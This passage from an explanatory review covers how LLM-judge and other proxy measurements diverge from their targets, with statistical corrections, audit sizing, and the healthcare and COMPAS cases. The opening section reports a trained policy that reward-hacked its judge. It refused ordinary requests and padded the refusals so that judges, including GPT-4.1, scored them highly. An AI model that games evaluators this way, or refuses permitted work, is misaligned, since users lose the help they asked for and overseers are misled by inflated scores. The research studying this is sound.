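| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Showed a similar decline |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned without examples from the gold judge | 85.1 | Stayed low or declined |

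Agreement on the fixed answers did not predict the outcome. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table led to overoptimization by the gold judge's standard, while the policy's score from the training judge kept rising. The judge that produced the highest gold scores had lower agreement, almost the same as that of another judge that failed.

The researchers then read more than 100 of the highest-scoring policy's answers. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about personal habits, and to surround the refusal with text that led the gold judge to treat the refusal as correct. Changing the gold judge's instructions several times did not fix this. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which serves as a judge in a public benchmark. There the policy beat the baseline model on about 90% of creative writing prompts and ranked above several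 much stronger models.

The gold judge gave excellent scores to the policy trained with the small reasoning judge, but that policy was useless to anyone who wanted the essay. Training had moved the policy away from the kind of answers in the original test set, and better agreement with the gold judge could not have protected against a weakness in the gold judge itself. The researchers discovered the weakness only by reading the answers.

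## How large is the gap when the target can be checked on a sample?

Expert labels usually cost too much to collect for every output, but developers can collect them for a sample and use the results to estimate how far the proxy is from the target overall. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests, and researchers have recently adapted their methods to LLM judges.

### Health costs and health needs

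One of the best-known comparisons between a proxy and its target comes from US healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that hospitals use to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The target was patients' need for care, but the developers had trained the tool to predict the cost of their care over the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

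The researchers had insurance and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare the scores with both costs and health. The tool looked fair when judged by patients' later costs, which at the median score averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at any given score.

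The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even a tool that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

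They also trained new models on different labels, using the same data and method. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions. Both models were reasonably good at predicting either outcome, so ordinary accuracy checks would not have shown how much the choice of label mattered.

Dollars and chronic conditions have no common scale, so the researchers compared groups with the same score instead of calculating a proxy gap. They also had health records for every patient, which is unusual. Developers who pay for each gold label need to work from a sample.

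### An audit, step by step

Suppose an LLM judge has graded 100,000 of a model's answers and passed 80% of them. The developer wants to know how many are correct.

The developer begins by drawing 200 answers at random. Choosing answers that look suspicious, or that are easy to check, would make the sample unlike the rest. Experts then mark each answer as right or wrong, preferably without seeing the judge's verdict. The results might look like this:

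| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say right | 146 | 8 | 154 |
| Experts say wrong | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Of the 200 sampled answers, the judge passed 160 and the experts approved 154, so the judge overstated accuracy by 3 percentage points. The judge passed 14 answers that the experts rejected and failed 8 that they approved, a net difference of 6.

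The table also gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes (146 of 154, or about 95%), and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails (32 of 46, or about 70%). The developer can use these two rates to correct the 80% figure for the full set, then estimate how much error the small sample might leave in the corrected figure.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let p be the pass rate and θ the true accuracy. Some passes are right answers that the judge accepted, and the rest are wrong answers that it failed to reject:

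p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a pass rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, this is 0.50/0.65 = 0.769. The true accuracy is 76.9%, and the judge overstates it by 3.1 points. (The table gave 3.0 because it used whole numbers of answers.)

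The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that is just as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers, and when J is 0 the formula is undefined.

Edwards and colleagues' own example shows how much the corrected estimate can depend on one person's test result. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity 96.9%, so the corrected estimate was 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none of them had, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. If two had, it would have been −1.0%, an impossible value. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate.

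The correction often produces negative estimates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise it for this in surveys of COVID-19, and also because researchers often treat the test's estimated error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen proposed a confidence interval that allows for uncertain error rates, but it performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a later version that adjusts for small samples. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

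### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average verdict over all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error in the sample:

θ = pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − gold label)

Verdicts and gold labels are 1 for a pass or a right answer and 0 otherwise. The average error in the table is 0.03. PPI subtracts this estimate of the proxy gap to get a corrected accuracy of 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. The method also works for scores from 0 to 10, as long as the experts use the same scale.

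A refinement called PPI++ lets the developer decide how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the experts' labels and adjusts them:

θ = experts' average in the sample + λ × (pass rate overall − pass rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 84% of the sample but only 80% of all the answers. The sample probably has a higher share of right answers than the full set, so the experts' average is probably too high. With λ = 1, which gives ordinary PPI, the developer lowers that average by the full 4 points, while λ = 0 means ignoring the judge and leaving the average unchanged. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the gold labels, and in this example it is about 0.72.

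### How many gold labels are enough?

In the example, the judge's error is +1 for the 6.9% of answers that are false passes, −1 for the 3.8% that are false fails, and 0 for the rest. The variance of the error is 0.069 + 0.038 − 0.031², or about 0.107. With 200 gold labels,

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.107/200) = 0.045

The margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way from such samples contain the true value. The 4.5-point margin is larger than the 3.1-point bias, so an audit of this size can rule out a large bias but can't establish that the judge overstates accuracy.

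Quadrupling the number of labels halves the margin. The developer would need about 430 labels to bring it down to 3.1 points, and about half of such audits would still miss the bias. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 900 labels, and a margin of one point would require about 4,100. These numbers are almost the same whether the judge has marked 100,000 answers or a million, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the gold labels.

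The choice of method also affects the margin:

| Method, with 200 randomly chosen gold labels | 95% margin for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone, ignoring the judge | 5.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.2 points |
| PPI | 4.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 4.3 points |

Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, Rogan-Gladen always has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for pass/fail labels, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. In the paper's simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge was right only 60% of the time.

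Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their condition implies that its accuracy must be at least 85%, and higher if the model's true accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

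Developers can narrow the Rogan-Gladen interval by choosing how many right and wrong answers to include among the gold labels. In the example, a random sample would contain 46 wrong answers and 154 right ones. The best split is roughly 76 wrong and 124 right, which reduces the margin from 6.2 to 5.8 points. This split is hard to arrange because nobody knows which answers are wrong until an expert has checked them. Sampling more of the answers that the judge marked wrong would find wrong ones faster, but it would distort the estimated error rates unless the developer reweighted the results.

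Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually easy because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. If the same judge graded a model that was right half the time, 200 labels split evenly would give an interval about 18 points wide.

A weak judge may add nothing to a small sample of human labels. Chen and colleagues took Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a random 10% as gold labels. Their 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost useless. A simple interval based only on the 41 to 49 gold labels would be roughly 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges, whose values of J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, don't seem to have helped even with PPI++.

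Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a judge is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, and the judge has marked far more answers than the experts have, then

effective number of labels = number of gold labels / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example ρ² is 0.47, so 200 gold labels combined with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 375 gold labels alone. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use when it is below 0.2. With very few gold labels, PPI can be worse than ignoring the judge, because the estimate of the judge's error is too noisy. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 gold labels. The statistics need at least that many to work, but an audit of 15 answers would still miss most biases.

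High agreement between judge and experts doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo simulated researchers comparing systems using uncorrected judge ratings on a five-point scale. By several measures of agreement, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a small bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

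### When a correction goes out of date

Now suppose the developer uses the judge as an automated grader in training. The model learns to produce the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, and its true accuracy falls from 76.9% to 70%. The judge now passes 98% of right answers, but its specificity has dropped to 0.40, so it also passes 60% of wrong ones. The new pass rate is

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.866

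If the developer keeps the old sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives

(0.866 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.871

After correction, accuracy appears to have risen by about 10 points, but it actually fell by 7. The corrected estimate is slightly further from the truth than the raw pass rate.

The old PPI correction also fails, but by less. The next table compares this case with one where the model actually improves and the judge's error rates stay the same.

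| | True accuracy | Pass rate | Old Rogan-Gladen correction | Old PPI correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.9% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| The model improves and the judge's error rates stay the same | 90.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| The model learns to exploit the judge | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.1% | 83.5% |

The middle row shows the main argument for Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers stay the same. PPI assumes that the judge's average error stays the same, but this normally changes with the share of right answers. Training against a judge tends to change which wrong answers the model produces, though, so Rogan-Gladen's assumption is likely to fail as well. The pass rates in the last two rows are similar, so a developer who looks only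 at the judge's verdicts can't tell which case applies.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data when researchers reuse one correction for two models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

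PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval also missed the true value. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, but warns that similar values do not prove that sharing a correction is safe.

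Training produces a different model, so the developer has to draw a new random sample from the trained policy's outputs and label it. With 200 new labels in the example, the expected estimate of the gap is 16.6 points, with a margin of 5.7. Thus 200 labels are enough to detect this bias, though they were too few to detect the original one. The old sample can't show the change, however many labels it has, because it doesn't contain the new kinds of wrong answer. For a similar reason, passing a fixed audit sample doesn't prove that a developer has fixed a judge's bias.

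The developer can be confident from the two audits that the gap has grown, since the increase is 13.5 points with a margin of 7.2. The audits don't quite establish that quality fell, because the drop in true accuracy is 6.9 points with the same margin. To settle that, the developer would need more labels, or could have experts mark both models' answers to the same questions, which removes some of the variation caused by easy and hard questions.

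### Errors in the gold labels

All these methods assume the gold labels are correct. If the experts make mistakes, the corrected figure is an estimate of how many answers the experts would approve. Collecting more of their labels makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mistakes.

Even random mistakes by the experts can bias the measured gap. Suppose the true accuracy is 76.9% and the experts misjudge 5% of answers at random. Because most answers are right, the experts wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly approve. They approve 74.2% of the answers, so the measured gap is 5.8 points instead of 3.1. If the developer knows the experts' error rate, the same algebra can correct for it. METR's adjustment for inconsistent maintainers is a simpler correction with the same purpose.

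Mistakes that experts share with the judge are harder to detect. Suppose the experts approve half of the judge's false passes, perhaps because a confident style makes both more likely to approve an answer. They would approve 80.4% of the answers before training, and the judge would seem to have almost no bias. After training, they would approve 79%, so the audit would find a gap of 7.6 points instead of 16.6, and a fall in accuracy of 1.4 points instead of 6.9.

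Using a second LLM to produce the gold labels makes shared mistakes more likely. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that models with similar architectures and training data tend to make similar errors, so agreement between them may reflect a shared bias. For example, the refusals that exploited the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study also worked on GPT-4.1.

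In Dell and Rambachan's view, the advantage of a gold standard is that it applies an explicit criterion that other people can inspect, dispute and improve, while nobody can read the rule a neural network has learned. They don't claim that human labels are always better.

Obermeyer and colleagues' measure of health is also imperfect. It counts diagnosed chronic conditions, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true difference in health was larger than the study found. The blood tests and blood pressure readings make the result more convincing because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although they too exist only for patients who were tested.

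### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling is safe but inefficient, because experts spend much of their time on answers the judge marked correctly. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose a more informative sample for estimating the correlation between a judge's scores and human ones.

Their method first has several other language models score all the outputs, which is inexpensive, and calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. Human raters label only that sample. The researchers reason that a sample typical of how the judge compares with other models is probably also typical of how it compares with people.

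Across 15 datasets, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, this would have saved up to $1,041.67 in experts' time. The trade-off is that the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. The method could do badly if the models all misjudge the same outputs in a way that people don't.

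Correlation also doesn't measure the gap, because a judge could score every answer 10 points higher than the experts do and correlate perfectly with them. To estimate the gap, developers can still label some kinds of output more heavily, as long as they choose at random within each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. If 10% of answers contain code and developers give them half the labels, the overall gap is 0.1 times the gap for answers with code plus 0.9 times the gap for the rest.

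### What an average can hide

The average gap can be small even when the gaps in individual subjects are large. Suppose half of a model's answers are about medicine and half about law, and the judge overstates accuracy by 13 points in medicine and understates it by 7 in law. The average gap is 3 points, but a developer who relied on it would badly misjudge the model's accuracy in both subjects. Training could also widen the average gap without introducing a new kind of mistake, by raising the pass rate of the medical answers while lowering their accuracy.

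Checking each group separately takes many more labels. If 200 labels are split evenly between two groups and the judge's errors are about as variable as before, the margin for each group is about 6.4 points. With ten groups of 20 labels each, the margin is about 14 points, which would hide most of the biases discussed here. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which groups matter most.

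The gap is also likely to be larger among the outputs a developer uses. In the running example, the judge overstates accuracy by 3.1 points across all answers because false fails offset more than half of the false passes. A developer who releases only the answers that pass excludes the false fails, so nothing offsets the false passes. Of the answers that pass, 8.7% are wrong before training and 20.8% after it. Training has the same problem because it reinforces the answers that pass.

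Similarly, the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study automatically selected only patients in the top 3% of scores. A random sample of 200 patients would contain about six of them, far too few to reveal a difference of one chronic condition between Black and White patients. An audit of a system that acts on the highest scores should include many more high-scoring cases than a random sample would, even though this widens the margin of error for the overall average.

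## What can be learned when the target can never be observed?

An audit needs gold labels, and for some targets nobody can collect any. To label even 200 released prisoners correctly, a researcher would have to know about every offence they committed, including those no victim reported and no officer saw. A person's considered preference, meaning what they would choose with enough time and information, is even harder to label, because people usually never get that time and information, and their answer may depend on how they deliberated. Asking a rater again tests only consistency, and asking more carefully produces another rating. Guerdan and colleagues therefore treat annotators' ratings, such as how toxic a comment is, as proxies for something unobserved.

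When the target can never be observed, labels alone can't show how common it is. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no labels from language models, and the argument applies to any label. Any pattern of labels could have arisen even if the labels had nothing to do with the truth, in which case the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, and neither does assuming that true cases are at least as likely as false ones to be labeled yes, because that still allows for no connection. To narrow the range, researchers need outside information about the size of the errors.

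### Bounds from an assumed arrest rate

Suppose police rearrest 30% of a group of released prisoners, and no arrest is wrongful. If police arrest between 40% and 75% of those who reoffend, then between 40% (0.30/0.75) and 75% (0.30/0.40) of the group reoffended. The two ranges match by coincidence. The proxy gap, which is the rearrest rate minus the reoffending rate, is therefore between −10 and −45 percentage points.

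The upper bound of 75% depends on the assumption that police arrest at least 40% of reoffenders, and the lower bound on the assumption that they arrest no more than 75%. Without the second assumption, police might have arrested every reoffender, and the lower bound would fall to 30%. Wrongful arrests make little difference here. If police also arrest 2% of the people who don't reoffend, the range becomes 38% to 74%. A larger group wouldn't narrow the range, because its width comes from the assumptions about how many reoffenders police arrest.

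Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty, including that more than a third of the group reoffended. Comparisons between groups are less certain. Suppose police rearrest 20% of a second group. Under the same assumption, between 27% and 50% of that group reoffended, which overlaps with the range for the first group. For example, if police arrest 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, half of each group reoffended.

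The same reasoning works for preferences. If 60 out of 100 raters choose answer A and up to 15 would change their minds on reflection, A's support after reflection is between 45% and 75%, so it may not have a majority. If 90 had chosen A, it would still have a majority.

Researchers have four main ways to go further:

| Method | Input | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Recorded labels and an assumed range of label error | A range of results, or the smallest error that would overturn a conclusion | The true error lies within the range |
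| Second imperfect source | Another record of the same target, such as a survey | A check on the first label, and sometimes an estimate of what both missed | The two sources do not share errors |
| Hidden-target model | Several proxies, or one proxy and outside knowledge of its errors | Estimates of the target and of the proxies' errors | The model describes correctly how the errors arise |
| Falsification test | A tool's scores, a proxy and an outcome the tool should not predict | Evidence that the tool predicts the proxy better, or an inconclusive result | The proxy is closer to the target than the unwanted outcome is |

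### Sensitivity analysis of COMPAS

ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have high COMPAS scores (a higher false positive rate). Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were more likely to have low scores (a higher false negative rate). One popular interpretation is that these differences reflect different rearrest rates and would disappear if the groups reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* by asking how the results would change if some people had reoffended without being caught.

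They call these people hidden recidivists. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that no arrests are wrongful and that all hidden recidivists are White. The assumed number of hidden recidivists therefore represents how many more White reoffenders than Black reoffenders escape arrest.

Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 White defendants, 20 with high scores and 20 with low scores. Of the other 60, 15 have high scores. The false negative rate is 20/40 = 50% and the false positive rate is 15/60 = 25%. Now suppose 12 of those 60 are hidden recidivists:

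| | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50% | 25% |
| All 12 have low scores | 32/52 = 62% | 15/48 = 31% |
| All 12 have high scores | 20/52 = 38% | 3/48 = 6% |

If another 12% of White defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended undetected, White and Black defendants would have equal reoffending rates. The racial difference in false positive rates would then shrink only if fewer than about 23% of these hidden recidivists had high scores, and the difference in false negative rates would shrink only if more than about 52% did. These conditions can't both hold, so equal reoffending rates would not eliminate the disparities. For most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists between high and low scores, the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

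The tool's overall accuracy is also uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recorded AUC for White defendants is about 0.69, but it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 with 5% hidden recidivists, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with 12%.

Defenders of COMPAS point out that it is calibrated by race, which means that Black and White defendants with the same score have similar rearrest rates. But it would fail a statistical test of calibration if as few as 20 defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. If these hidden recidivists had to be more evenly spread across the scores, 30 would be enough.

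Label error can also make a fair tool look unfair. The researchers built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped detection, the tool could have been calibrated for reoffending. (One passage in the paper describes the tool as underestimating White offenders' risk, but the regression result and the proposed correction both fit an overestimate.)

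The extreme cases are unlikely, since nothing suggests that undetected reoffenders all have the same score. The assumption that the hidden recidivists are White may also be wrong for some crimes. It is plausible for drug offences, but in the data from 16 states, police made arrests in a smaller share of robberies by Black offenders than of robberies by White offenders. Researchers can run the method with different assumptions, but it can't show which are correct. It does show that claims for or against the racial fairness of COMPAS can depend on label errors too small to rule out.

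### Crime surveys and self-reports

A second data source can narrow the range of assumptions. Victim surveys, for example, include crimes that nobody reported to the police, but they count offences without identifying the offenders, so they can't show whether a particular released prisoner reoffended. They also miss drug sales, and victims may forget a crime or prefer not to mention one committed by a relative.

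Self-report surveys ask people about their own offending, so they can cover drug crimes and link offences to individuals. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys as evidence that the racial gap in drug arrests does not come from a similar gap in drug use or sales. But people may hide their crimes, and if one group hides more than another, the survey will also be biased. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) counts self-reports as another proxy and calls the true crime rate "empirically inaccessible".

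Two incomplete sources can be combined to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose police rearrest 30% of a group, 40% admit an offence in a survey, and 20% fall into both groups. If neither source contains false positives, at least 30 + 40 − 20 = 50% reoffended. If being arrested also has no effect on whether a reoffender admits it, police probably arrested the same share of all reoffenders as of those who admitted an offence, which is half (20 out of 40). That would mean 30/0.5 = 60% reoffended.

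This estimate depends on the two sources being independent. People whom police have already arrested may be more willing to admit an offence because they have less to hide. That would inflate the overlap and make 60% too low. The same figures could arise from a reoffending rate of 75%, at which independent sources would have overlapped by 16 points instead of 20.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a related check, which is to train a model on one proxy and test it on others. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk that authorities will take a child into care. Coston and colleagues describe a study that found that children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is fairly good evidence, because an injury doesn't depend on a caseworker's decision the way removal from home does, but we can learn less from it about neglect that causes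 no injury.

### When two proxies share an error

Agreement between proxies is convincing only if the proxies are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 people reoffended, and two records each flag 60% of the reoffenders and 10% of the others. Each record classifies 75 people correctly.

| | Errors independent | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| People on whom the records agree | 67 | 100 |
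| Chance that someone flagged by both reoffended | 97% | 86% |

The records agree more often when their errors are identical, but the second record then adds no information. Someone flagged by both has an 86% chance of having reoffended, the same as if only one record had been checked. This could happen if both records came from the same police reports. Agreement alone can't distinguish this case from two highly accurate records.

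LLM judges are somewhere between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives

effective number of judges = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same average correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, ignoring shared errors made a difference look statistically significant when it was not.

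Choosing more accurate judges or models from different companies may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. The judges may share a bias, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, and the data were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

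### Statistical models of a hidden target

With three or more proxies, researchers can estimate the target and the proxies' error rates together. Three yes-or-no proxies can produce eight patterns of answers, such as yes-yes-no. Because the patterns' shares add up to 100%, they provide seven independent numbers. That matches the seven unknowns, which are the share of items whose true answer is yes and each proxy's sensitivity and specificity. Two proxies provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Dawid and Skene published the classic version of this model in 1979. It assumes that the proxies' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. The proxies must also be better than chance, or researchers can't tell which of the model's two groups contains the items whose true answer is yes.

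Some texts are hard for every language model, which violates the assumption that the models' errors are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens this assumption by requiring independence only among texts with similar measured features, such as length, style and estimated difficulty. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families. Researchers with more than three proxies can also partly test the assumption. Any shared error that the measured features don't capture will still bias the result. Prediction-powered inference needs no assumption about the judge's errors, but it needs gold labels.

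Chen and colleagues doubt that language models are independent, because the models share training data and methods. They instead calculate bounds using minimum values for each model's sensitivity and specificity. In an example with three older models and 1,000 responses, experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic, and the bounds on that share were 50% to 71%. The range widened to 35% to 73% when the researchers used only the number of toxic votes, without recording which model cast them. Unanimous votes could also be wrong, since all three models passed 14% of the toxic responses. However, the error rates came from the expert labels, and no equivalent exists for total offending.

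Mikhaeil and colleagues replace the missing labels with prior knowledge. Their hierarchical Bayesian model treats the target as an unknown quantity and combines the recorded data with probability distributions, called priors, that represent what researchers already believe about the measurement process. They tested it on the simulated population that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used. Leaving out random variation, the model is

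offending = β × neighbourhood policing

arrests = α × neighbourhood policing + γ × offending

Substituting the first line into the second gives

arrests = (α + γβ) × neighbourhood policing

The data determine the sum α + γβ but not its parts. If the sum is 0.3 and γ is 0.4, the whole effect could come from police making more arrests (α = 0.3, β = 0), or part of it could come from people in heavily policed areas offending more (α = 0.1, β = 0.5). More arrest data would not distinguish these cases, so the researchers have to supply fairly precise priors for β and γ.

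With priors centred on the correct values, the model predicted offending better than ordinary regressions and about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. This result depended on knowing the correct values, which the researchers did because they had created the population. When they centred the priors on wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β also made the errors differ systematically between neighbourhoods.

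A test on diabetes was more realistic. The model learned only from diagnoses, but the researchers could check its predictions against blood sugar measurements. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. The researchers used these figures to set a higher threshold for diagnosis among uninsured people, and the corrected model predicted actual diabetes better than regressions on diagnoses. This worked because there was already an estimate of how often doctors missed the disease. Without one, as with crime, researchers can only try a range of values and see how much the predictions change.

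### Separating measurement from prediction

A predictive tool's accuracy on new cases is not enough to show that it works, though developers often present it as evidence. Guerdan and colleagues explain why by dividing the tool into two models. A measurement model connects the recorded data to the target, and a prediction model estimates the result from what is known about a new person. Using rearrest as the label for reoffending amounts to a measurement model that treats the two as the same. Testing the tool on new cases evaluates only the prediction model, because those cases are also labeled by rearrest.

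Their framework uses a causal diagram of how past decisions produced the data to identify which biases could affect the label. It depends on the diagram being right, and it does not estimate the target. When a decision can't change the outcome, as when annotators rate a comment, measurement error is the only one of the framework's five biases that applies. When a decision can change the outcome, as in bail decisions, the other four apply too. Selective labels and selection bias come from the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Intervention effects are a problem because, if someone under supervision does not reoffend, the record can't show whether the person was low-risk or the supervision worked. Confounding occurs when something missing from the data, such as a defendant's family support, affects both the judge's decision and later offending.

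Of the 72 experiments they reviewed on human decisions made with algorithmic help, 66 ignored all of these problems and treated the label as the target. They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a tool that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. For example, a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would still reflect every difference in policing that affects who is rearrested.

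### Does COMPAS predict age better than rearrest?

A test might show that a tool predicts the wrong thing even if nobody can show that it predicts the right one. Coston (2026) proposes such a test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. A measurement has discriminant validity if it does not capture something it isn't supposed to measure. Coston asked whether COMPAS risk scores predict rearrest within two years better than they predict being under 25. Age may be a legitimate input, but a risk score should reflect more than a person's age.

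The test uses a separate set of cases to convert each score into two probabilities, one for rearrest and one for being under 25. It then calculates how wrong each probability is for each person and compares the two errors. The starting assumption is that the scores predict age at least as well as rearrest, and the scores pass only if there is strong evidence against this. Coston ran the same test with being Black in place of being under 25.

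COMPAS passed neither test. The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the 0.025 threshold for two tests. Coston considers the results inconclusive because a tool can fail for lack of data, although the age result in particular raises doubts about whether the scores measure more than youth.

The age result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because rare outcomes are easier to predict with a small average error. Suppose 45% of defendants are rearrested and 20% are under 25. Even after being converted into probabilities, a random score would give everyone a 45% chance of rearrest and a 20% chance of being under 25. The average squared error would be 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25 for rearrest and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for age, so the score would appear to predict age better. Being under 25 seems to be much rarer than rearrest in the COMPAS data, since among people with scores in the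 top quarter, 31% were under 25 and 68% were rearrested. The same problem could explain why a law school admissions model failed the test for race, in data where 93% of people were White.

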